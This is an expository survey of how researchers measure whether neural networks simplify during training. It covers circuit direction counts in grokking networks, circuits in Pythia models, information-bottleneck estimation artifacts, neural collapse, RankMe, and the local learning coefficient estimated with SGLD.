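Generalizing circuits also don't have to be small. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used its learning rules to produce networks with either a concentrated or a distributed circuit for addition modulo 31. Under greedy neuron removal, the concentrated kind tolerated the loss of 23 neurons and the distributed kind 61.

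### Counting directions by accuracy and by output

Merrill and colleagues' count depends only on whether predictions change, so it can fall either because the circuit has become simpler or because margins have grown. The hinge loss in the parity experiment limits margin growth because increasing a margin beyond 1 doesn't lower the loss any further.

Mehendale and Chopra separated the two effects by counting directions in two ways:

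1. Keep the k largest singular directions of one weight matrix and leave the rest of the network unchanged.
2. For the accuracy-based count, find the smallest k that keeps 99% of test accuracy.
3. For the output-based count, find the smallest k that changes the outputs on the test inputs by at most 10%. The size of the change is the norm of the difference between the new and old outputs, divided by the norm of the old ones. With cross-entropy, first subtract each input's average output, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities.

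They applied both counts to the 128 directions in the first layer of their one-hidden-layer network. The accuracy-based count fell from 110 around the grokking onset, at step 12,500, to 65 by step 20,000. The output-based count was 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000. Between those two steps the median margin grew from 0.105 to 0.470, so the network's answers had become harder to change, although its outputs still depended on just as many directions.

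| Loss | Checkpoint | Accuracy-based count | Output-based count | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Step 11,000, before onset | 119 | 122 | 0.03 |
| Squared error | Step 20,000 | 65 | 122 | 0.47 |
| Squared error | Step 100,000 | 89 | 127 | 0.61 |
| Cross-entropy | Last before onset | 113 | 121 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | First after onset | 92 | 119 | 5.9 |
| Cross-entropy | End of training | 51 | 81 | 9.4 |

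The directions that the accuracy-based count discards still affect accuracy. In the network trained with squared error, adding random noise to them reduced accuracy to 71%, while adding the same noise to the directions the count keeps reduced accuracy only to 92%. An output-based count of 122 is also hard to interpret on its own, because the count was 116 for an untrained network and 123 for networks trained on random labels.

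The output-based count is also biased. Under squared error, the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96, and this pattern contains every frequency in equal strength. Removing one frequency from a network that matches its targets changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is over the 10% limit, so a high count was almost guaranteed. Networks trained with cross-entropy don't have to match such a pattern, and their output-based count did fall, but mostly long after grokking.

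In the one-layer transformer, both counts fell. Three thousand steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 16%, the outputs depended on 27 to 53 directions, depending on the matrix. At the onset they depended on 11 to 17, and at the end of training on 8 to 13. In transformers that memorized but never grokked, the outputs still depended on two to nine times as many directions. The drop in the one-layer transformer coincided with the rise in excluded loss, which suggests that the extra directions had belonged to the memorizing parts.

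The final number also matches the algorithm. About four frequencies hold 90% of the embedding's strength, and each needs a cosine and a sine, so there should be eight directions. The network with one hidden layer spread its weights over about 45 of the 48 available frequencies. It reads the two input numbers separately, so each frequency takes four directions instead of two.

It therefore makes sense to report both counts and the median margin for a new run. If only the accuracy-based count falls, growing margins are the likely cause. A fall in the output-based count is better evidence of a simpler circuit, but Mehendale and Chopra found that forcing low rank from the start didn't make grokking happen sooner.

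### Circuits in language models

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers choose one narrow behavior and look for the parts that control it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithm behind such a behavior often stays the same during training while individual components change. It compared attention heads and whole layers, and more recent work examines single neurons.

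Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. After "The key to the cabinet", the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet" the reverse. The agreement gap is the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. They measured a group of neurons in two ways:

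- **Necessity:** the share of the gap that disappears when the neurons' activations are fixed at their average values.
- **Sufficiency:** how far the gap moves toward its value for the other sentence when the neurons take their activations from that sentence, as a share of the full difference.

In the final one-billion-parameter model, for example, fixing a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head at their average values reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Its sufficiency was 83%.

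To compare checkpoints, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position and estimated the fewest that were at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient:

| Training step | Neurons needed | Leading attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
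| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

The behavior changed little over this period. Accuracy went from 99.0% to 94.8% and the gap from 3.21 to 3.48. A growing gap can't easily explain the fall in the number of neurons, since both measures are shares of the gap and it barely grew. Most of the fall came before step 8,000, however, so the simplification happened while performance on this one task was nearly constant but the model's overall loss was still dropping.

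The pattern held in eight of ten smaller Pythia models, where the count fell from 345–766 neurons to 6–58. The other two runs had loss spikes late in training, and their circuits grew again. In one, the count rose from 35 to 255, and only one of the original 35 neurons remained. The exact numbers depend on the 50% threshold. At 70%, the count for the one-billion-parameter model rebounded at the last checkpoint.

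The neurons behind a behavior can keep changing after the behavior is stable. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked 169 elements of the Python language in OpenCoder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, over two trillion tokens. For each element, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. For 16 elements, the grammar determines what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y", so Wilam could measure the loss at exactly those points. That loss levelled off within the first 4% of training.

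The model then came to depend more on the selected neurons. At 84 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.25 more than removing a random set did, and by the end of training the difference was 0.40. But the set kept changing throughout. Only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still in it at the end, and removing the old set then did no measurably more harm than removing a random one. To check that the test could detect settling, Wilam added artificial examples of it to the data. The test detected 99% of the abrupt examples, but found that none of the 169 real elements had settled.

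This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues, who found that 18 of the 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were still in the final circuit. The studies select neurons differently, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Yao and colleagues choose a few dozen neurons by their effect on the answer, while Wilam chooses 7,373 by how strongly they respond, and many of these may have little effect on the answer. Wilam's set also has a fixed size, so it can show whether the outputs depend more on the current neurons over time, but not whether the circuit shrinks.

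Tracking features avoids some of these problems, because a feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint. In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, accuracy on agreement tasks was stable from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens, yet some features, including one that responds to prepositions, mattered almost only at the later checkpoint. The features also became more abstract over training. This is a change in the kind of features the model used, and it doesn't show that the model used fewer of them.

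### Where circuit tracking falls short

Different methods often find different circuits for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two standard methods to six tasks in five models. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. A change between checkpoints therefore means little unless the method stays the same, and it is more convincing if a second method also shows it. Yao and colleagues repeated their ranking with a second method on the final model, and the two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

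Circuits also differ from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found that the neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Circuits built from attention heads and whole layers were much more consistent, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as it damaged that task. In OLMo-2-1B, the share of components that recurred across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, whereas steady consolidation would have made it rise.

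Trends can also depend on the model. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) followed concepts through the training of seven models. The concepts' measured effect on the output ended higher than it began in five models, ended lower in one, and was mixed in the seventh. Even within one model, performance on a task can temporarily get worse while the loss on ordinary text keeps falling. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes such a dip in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, on a task that requires naming the right person at the end of a sentence. The final circuit showed no sign of the dip.

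Manual work is a bigger obstacle to doing this at a larger scale than computing power. Yao and colleagues scored every neuron of the one-billion-parameter Pythia at one position in about 40 seconds on a single graphics card. But they had to construct pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one respect, and they added and removed neurons by hand to build the 18-neuron circuit. That circuit covers one route for one rule of English grammar, and it fails when an adverb such as "often" comes before the verb.

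## Measuring the activations: dimension, class spread and information

Tracing a circuit takes manual work for every behavior. Measuring activations takes much less. Researchers run the same examples through each checkpoint, record the hidden states and compute a number from them. The number can describe how much the states reveal about the input, how tightly examples of one class cluster, or how many dimensions the states occupy. The first measure, information, is the most disputed because estimates of it can fall steadily while the true value stays constant.

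### The claim of a separate compression phase

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) made prominent the claim that networks first fit their data and then compress it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the mutual information I(X; T), the average number of bits that a layer's activity T reveals about the input X. It equals H(X) − H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input before seeing the activity minus the uncertainty left afterwards. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X; T) is 12 bits if the layer gives each input its own pattern of activity, but only 1 bit if half the inputs share one pattern and the rest share another.

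They also tracked I(T; Y), the information about the right answer Y. An efficient layer would keep the information needed to predict Y and discard the rest of the input. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck.

Their network sorted 12-bit inputs, of which there are 4,096, into two classes. Its hidden layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and each unit used tanh, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. They trained it with SGD and no weight decay, typically on 85% of the inputs. To calculate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each unit's output with its bin, and counted the resulting patterns over all 4,096 inputs. They repeated this for 50 random initializations.

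The layers gained information about the answer for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input for thousands more. The switch came near epoch 350, about when the average gradient became smaller than its variation between batches. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that gradient noise was moving the weights at random among settings that fit the data, erasing irrelevant detail about the input. They believed that this compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. But in the networks they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers also lost information about the right answer as they compressed, which is evidence against this explanation.

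### How the bins produced the fall

tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the exact activity of a tanh layer almost always identifies the input. As Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, the true mutual information is therefore constant at 12 bits for these 4,096 inputs, and infinite for continuous ones. When they made the bins smaller, the estimate approached 12 bits throughout training. The fall that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw must have come from the bins.

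Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, a paper first presented in 2018, explained the mechanism with a single hidden unit. The unit computes tanh(wX), where X follows a standard normal distribution. With 30 bins, the estimate depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
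| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins around zero, while a large weight pushes nearly all of them close to −1 or 1. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls, even though the exact output determines X in every row.

The output of a ReLU unit has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive values over more bins. When Saxe and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the same task, the estimate rose and never fell. In a larger network trained on handwritten digits and measured with a different estimator, compression also appeared with tanh but not with ReLU. In the original tanh network, spacing the bins evenly over each unit's input instead of its output was enough to remove the compression from most layers.

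They also tested the proposed cause of compression and its link to generalization. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no batch noise, produced about as much compression as SGD. The change in the gradients also occurred in ReLU networks that didn't compress. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted, and ReLU networks generalized without compressing.

The problem also arises when the estimator adds noise instead of using bins, as the two-weight network from earlier shows. Its hidden value is ax. Suppose x is standard normal and the estimator adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden value to make the information finite. The estimate is then ½ log₂(1 + a²) bits. Moving the weights from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) lowers it from 2.0 to 0.5 bits, while moving them from (0.25, 4) to (1, 1) raises it from 0.04 to 0.5 bits. Both moves leave the output unchanged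 and reduce the sum of squared weights by the same amount, so weight decay could either raise or lower the estimate.

### Evidence since the dispute began

Some later work did find compression in ReLU networks. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports it using estimators that adapt to the network's activity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment that found compression on a task with both relevant and irrelevant information. It also cites a meta-analysis that found the results depend strongly on the choice of estimator. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) finds clear compression phases where the standard measure shows none, but it uses a different quantity, based on information that inputs reveal only together.

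A network can also discard irrelevant information without reducing the total information its activations carry about the input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. Information about the other 70 grew at first and then fell, while information about the whole input didn't fall. This compression happened while the network was still fitting the data, not in a separate phase.

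Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding random noise to the hidden units during both training and testing. A network that classified handwritten digits made 51 errors with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 50 without noise. When noise is added, I(X; T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that the next layer can tell apart. It fell in some networks because examples of the same class moved closer together. Ordinary networks without noise also formed such clusters, and the binned estimate tracked the clustering. The 2017 experiments had therefore detected real clustering in the activations, not a loss of information.

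In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. For such a layer, I(X; T) is the entropy of its patterns. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, and in a large majority of experiments this entropy had fallen at least 25% from its maximum by the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the entropy ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the network had reduced its images to about ten patterns, one for each digit.

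However, in the networks whose full trajectories were plotted, entropy was highest at the first epoch, so its fall didn't follow a fitting phase. Random initial weights give binary units random patterns, which already have high entropy. More compressed networks also didn't consistently generalize better. The relationship depended on the task, the architecture and the amount of weight decay.

Low information in the activations is not enough to guarantee generalization. In theory, a network could memorize every training example and still map each one to a single hidden pattern for its class. Its activations would be as compressed as possible, but all the memorized detail would be in the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the related point that a guarantee must also account for the information the learned weights contain about the training sample if researchers measure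 the hidden representation on the same sample the network learned it from.

### Checking an estimate of information

These checks would have caught most of the problems above:

- **Work out the true value first.** If the network is deterministic and its activations are continuous, the estimate mostly reflects the bins or the added noise. It is then better to report it as a measure of clustering at that resolution.
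- **Change the resolution.** Repeat the calculation with bins half as wide and twice as wide. A fall that appears at only one width is weak evidence.
- **Compare it with its ceiling.** With N examples, a simple count of patterns can't give more than log₂ N bits, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 examples. Nothnagel and Geiger found that counts become unreliable for binary layers with more than about ten units at that sample size. In wide layers, the estimate can sit at the ceiling and look constant whatever the network does.
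- **Rescale the activations.** Apply the ReLU rescaling described earlier, which leaves the output unchanged. If the estimate changes a lot, a trend over training may only reflect growing weights.

The control runs described earlier, especially the one with random labels, matter here as well.

### Neural collapse

If the network's task is classification, it is possible to measure the clusters directly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers long after the training error had reached zero. The training loss was still falling as the margins grew. Four things happened in the last hidden layer:

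1. Examples of each class moved closer to their class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and spread out at equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −1/9 for ten classes.
3. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer became the same as choosing the class with the nearest average.

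Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse. The usual measure of the first change is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C. Σ_W is the covariance of examples around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the class averages don't differ.

For two equally large classes with one-dimensional activations, this is the variance within a class divided by the variance between classes, then halved:

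| Class averages | Standard deviation within each class | Collapse measure |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| −10 and 10 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

The measure is the same for the last two rows, which differ only in scale. This insensitivity to scale is an advantage over fixed bins. But the measure is also the same for the second and third rows, although the classes have become tighter in one and moved apart in the other. The two variances are therefore worth plotting separately.

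Complete collapse also fixes the dimension of the activations. With ten classes, the equally spaced class averages vary equally along nine directions, so the effective rank of the last hidden layer is exactly 9, no matter how complicated the images or the computation in earlier layers.

Later work limits what we can infer about generalization from collapse. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found that collapse often occurs on the training data but not on test data, and that in some cases longer training made the last layer's features less useful for a new task. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* showed that networks can generalize without collapse. The measure of collapse uses only training examples and their labels, so a network that has memorized shuffled labels could score just as well.

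Language models can't fully collapse in this way. A perfectly even arrangement of C class averages needs C − 1 dimensions, and a language model has far more possible next tokens than hidden dimensions. The same text can also have several plausible continuations, so its hidden state has no single class to collapse to. Researchers therefore usually measure how many dimensions the hidden states occupy.

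### RankMe and spectral decay

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the dimension of hidden states at many checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. For each checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Run 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through the model. Save the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each passage.
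2. Subtract the average state and compute the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along each principal direction.
3. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and compute RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).
4. Fit a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). The exponent α shows how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next.

RankMe is the effective rank of the states, calculated from variances. The variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so large directions count for more than in the effective rank of weight matrices. In the earlier example, singular values of 13, 1, 1 and 1 gave an effective rank of 2.0. Squaring them first gives 1.1, so RankMe isn't directly comparable with the effective rank of a weight matrix.

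A larger α means fewer directions contain most of the variance. If the variances of a 2,048-dimensional state followed the power law exactly, RankMe would be about 1,590 for α = 0.5, about 280 for α = 1 and about 5 for α = 2. Real spectra only roughly follow a power law, so it helps to report both α and RankMe.

The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the OLMo-2 models had 1 billion and 7 billion. Li and colleagues found the same three phases across these models:

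| Phase | RankMe | α | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Rises | Repeated itself regardless of context |
| Expansion | Rises, typically two- to threefold | Falls | Came to match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression | Falls | Rises | Improved at factual questions |

The warmup phase coincides with the increase in the learning rate. The low dimension in this phase resembles the collapse that Gopalani and Hu saw during an early plateau, and it is a sign that the model has learned very little. The later fall in RankMe happens when the model already works well. RankMe alone can't distinguish these two cases, so it has to be read together with the loss.

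The pattern held across sample sizes, passage lengths and datasets, and also in intermediate layers. Training doesn't always end after the three phases, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model went through further expansion and compression late in training. These results show that activations can switch from spreading out to contracting without a matching turn in the loss curve. The loss was still falling slowly throughout, however, so this isn't strictly simplification at nearly constant loss.

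### Short phrases and factual questions

Li and colleagues compared the phases with two kinds of learning in the Pythia models. To measure memorization of short phrases, they used an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of these matches were at most five tokens long. The memorization score is the rank correlation between the ∞-gram model's probabilities for the answers and the language model's.

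This score rose during the expansion phase, peaked near the end of it, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases.

Across checkpoints of the five Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, the correlation between RankMe and SciQ accuracy ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because checkpoints from one run aren't independent and any two quantities that both trend over time will correlate. The training loss was also falling, which could explain the higher accuracy. Accuracy also rose during the expansion phase, when RankMe was rising. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Separating RankMe from the loss would require comparing models with matched loss.

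### A lower RankMe doesn't mean fewer useful directions

Li and colleagues tested whether a model with lower RankMe needs fewer directions. In the last layer of six models, they either kept only the principal directions with the most variance or removed them. SciQ questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
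|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Pythia-1B did no better than guessing on SciQ with only its 10 highest-variance directions. Removing those directions slightly improved its accuracy, and the same removal changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in all six models. The information needed for SciQ is mostly in directions with less variance. The fall in RankMe therefore shows that variance became more concentrated, not that the model's answers depended on fewer directions.

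The number of directions that the answers depend on could still have fallen during training. Researchers could check this by applying Mehendale and Chopra's output-based count to the activations at many checkpoints.

### A toy model of expansion and compression

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model with cross-entropy loss. The model had more classes than feature dimensions, and some classes were much more common than others, as with words in a language. The model first separated the common classes. As its predictions for those classes became more confident, its features spread out and RankMe rose. Finally, it began to separate the rare classes. It had no unused dimensions left, so it placed most of the information about the rare classes along the direction that was already largest, and RankMe fell.

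They then changed one condition at a time:

| Setting | Later fall in RankMe? |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, unequal classes, fewer dimensions than needed | Yes |
| Equally common classes | No |
| Three dimensions for four classes | No |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | No |

The third row fits the geometry of neural collapse, because three dimensions are exactly enough for four equally spaced class averages. When trained with squared error on classes of unequal frequency, the model learned only the most common classes.

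The accompanying proof shows that each singular value grows at a rate equal to its size times a factor that can differ between directions. If that factor were the same in every direction, the ratios between singular values would stay constant, and so would RankMe. The fall in RankMe therefore requires the largest singular value to grow proportionally faster than the others, which the simulation shows but the proof doesn't guarantee. The equations contain neither weight decay nor gradient noise, so activations can concentrate in fewer directions without either. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Pythia and OLMo-2, because making words equally common for a real language model would change its task.

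### RankMe after pretraining

Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, through three stages of training after it had learned to predict text. RankMe rose during the first two stages, when the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during the third, reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program confirmed were correct, such as solutions to math problems.

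They tested the effect of reinforcement learning on competition math, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps, the model was better than its starting point at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how this can happen:

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
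|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 1% | 48% | 96% |
| After | 50% | 0.1% | 51% | 61% |

The model becomes much more reliable on A but almost stops finding the solution to B. With 16 attempts the gain is slightly larger than the loss, but with 256 attempts the old model would usually have solved both.

A lower RankMe is consistent with a narrower range of solutions but may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning also changed the objective and the training data. A better test would be to keep RankMe from falling during the same reinforcement learning and check whether pass@256 still falls.

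### Information in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, returned to the information bottleneck at a much larger scale. Counting patterns unit by unit would need far too much memory for a large language model, so they used a softer kind of bin:

1. Rescale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions and turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
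3. Average the shares over all tokens and compute their entropy, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Average this over layers to get H(Z).
4. Do the same for each input token separately and average the results to get H(Z|X). The information about the input is I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

They used the same method to estimate information about the text that follows. The ratio of this to the information about the input measures how efficiently the model compresses, with 1 as the optimum.

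In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, information about the input token and information about the following token both rose at first. As the loss on ordinary web text began to flatten, the former fell while the latter stayed high. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described the same order of events, although here the loss never stopped falling completely. The pattern remained with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of text. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum.

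"Compression" here means a fall in I(X; Z), which can happen because the states come to depend more on context. Suppose H(Z) is 0.80 and H(Z|X) is 0.70, so I(X; Z) is 0.10. If the model starts to represent "bank" and other words differently in different sentences, H(Z|X) might rise to 0.74. I(X; Z) would then fall to 0.06, even though the states as a whole were just as spread out. Greater dependence on context may matter for performance. Across 47 open models, those that devoted a larger share of their information to context tended to do better on benchmarks, but the models also differed in size, data and training, so this isn't a comparison at matched loss.

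The results partly conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found a compression phase in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Conklin and colleagues found that the same model was still expanding late in training, and suggest that it had seen too little data. Li and colleagues used RankMe, which depends on the variance of the final token's states, including their length. The soft bins used by Conklin and colleagues depend only on the direction of the states and take each token's identity into account. The two groups also measured different layers, but this is less likely to explain the conflict, because Li and colleagues saw their phases in intermediate layers too. Without applying both measures to the same states, it is unclear which difference matters.

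### Two kinds of compression on different timetables

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, measured two further kinds of compression in a single experiment. They fed the activity of a fixed random network of 500 units into a layer of ten units, to predict the next step of a chaotic system such as the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection. They used gradient descent to train only the ten-unit layer, and regression to fit the final prediction to that layer's activity.

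They call the first kind parameter-space compression. It measures whether networks with different settings, such as the strength of their internal connections, learn to encode the same thing. For each group of 100 networks, they estimated how much the quality of the learned representation revealed about a network's settings, and how much the raw activity of the 500 units revealed. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first estimate to the second, so it is 1 if the learned representation reveals nothing about the settings and 0 if it reveals as much as the raw activity.

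State-space compression measures whether the learned representation predicts its own next state better than the individual units do. The score is the information the representation provides about its next state, minus the sum of the information each unit provides about that state, with a correction for overlap between pairs of units. The score was negative throughout because the 500 units share a lot of information, and only its changes are meaningful.

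| | Parameter-space compression | State-space compression |
|---|---|---|
| Course of training | Rose from 0.78 to 0.96 | Fell until about epoch 10, then rose |
| Halfway through its rise | Epoch 8 | Epoch 40 |
| With scrambled targets | Rose to about 0.85 and levelled off | Fell but didn't recover |

In the scrambled runs, the network had to predict either the right values in the wrong order or values from a different sequence. These controls show that much of the early rise in parameter-space compression doesn't depend on learning the task, so that rise alone isn't evidence that the networks had begun to learn the motion. The later rise in state-space compression appeared only when there was a real temporal pattern to learn.

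The prediction error fell throughout training, so this experiment doesn't show simplification at nearly constant loss either. Neither score counts dimensions, and the trainable layer had ten units from start to finish. The first score also requires many networks with different settings, so it can't show whether a single run has become simpler. Because the two halfway points are 32 epochs apart, two researchers could study the same networks and disagree about when compression began, depending on which kind they measured.

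## Measuring the loss landscape: the local learning coefficient and curvature

Curvature and the local learning coefficient (LLC) both describe how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, but one can indicate that a network is getting simpler when the other does not. The LLC is also hard to estimate.

### Volume near a minimum

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above it. For small ε,

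V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and the logarithm drops out when m = 1. The loss here is the average over the whole data distribution, not just the training set.

With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has volume 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10. In general, a loss of w^(2k) gives an LLC of 1/(2k). *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) uses this rule to connect the LLC with other measures of geometry.

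When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC add up:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Hessian at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | Two positive eigenvalues |
| 100w₁² + 100w₂² | 1 | Two eigenvalues, each 100 times larger |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1/2 | One positive eigenvalue, one zero |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | All zeros |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | All zeros |

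If the loss depends quadratically on each of d weights, the LLC is d/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that affect the loss, though a weight that affects it only through w⁴ adds 1/4 instead of 1/2.

### What each measure misses

The LLC doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, as the first two rows of the table show. In the two-weight network from earlier, which computes abx, the zero-loss set is the curve ab = 1. The band of weights with loss at most ε is 2√(2ε/(a² + b²)) wide. It is 2.8 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (4, 0.25), but its width is proportional to √ε everywhere on the curve, so the LLC is 1/2 at every point. Moving from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) lowers both the squared norm and the Hessian trace from 16.06 to 2 but doesn't change the LLC.

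This can also be an advantage. The rescaling of ReLU neurons, which can distort the norm and effective rank, doesn't affect the LLC.

The Hessian contains only second derivatives, so at the origin it is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, although their LLCs differ by a factor of two. Counting its zero eigenvalues finds flat directions, but can't distinguish a weight that affects the loss through w⁴ from one that doesn't affect it at all. In large networks, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue depend mostly on the most sharply curved directions, so changes in the many nearly flat ones hardly affect them.

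In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the LLC and the curvature rose together at first. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, and after step 120,000 the opposite happened. The Hessian statistics did not reveal three of the four boundaries between training stages. The researchers had defined those boundaries from the LLC curve, so this shows that the measures disagree but not which one is more useful.

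### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Exact calculation works only in special cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, which is useful for test problems but not for networks with thousands of weights. Researchers instead change the weights at random, favoring settings with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

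LLC estimate = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Here w* is the checkpoint, L is the loss, and E is the average over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The number of examples n and the inverse temperature β matter only through their product. A larger nβ keeps the samples at lower loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to the checkpoint.

The formula works because the average loss of the samples depends on the shape of the minimum. Without γ, the average is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct LLCs.

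The usual sampling method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise:

1. Start from a copy of the checkpoint and record its loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data.
3. Update the weights by w ← w − (δ/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √δ·ξ, where δ is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, discard the early ones if necessary, and average the losses. Run several of these chains from the same checkpoint.
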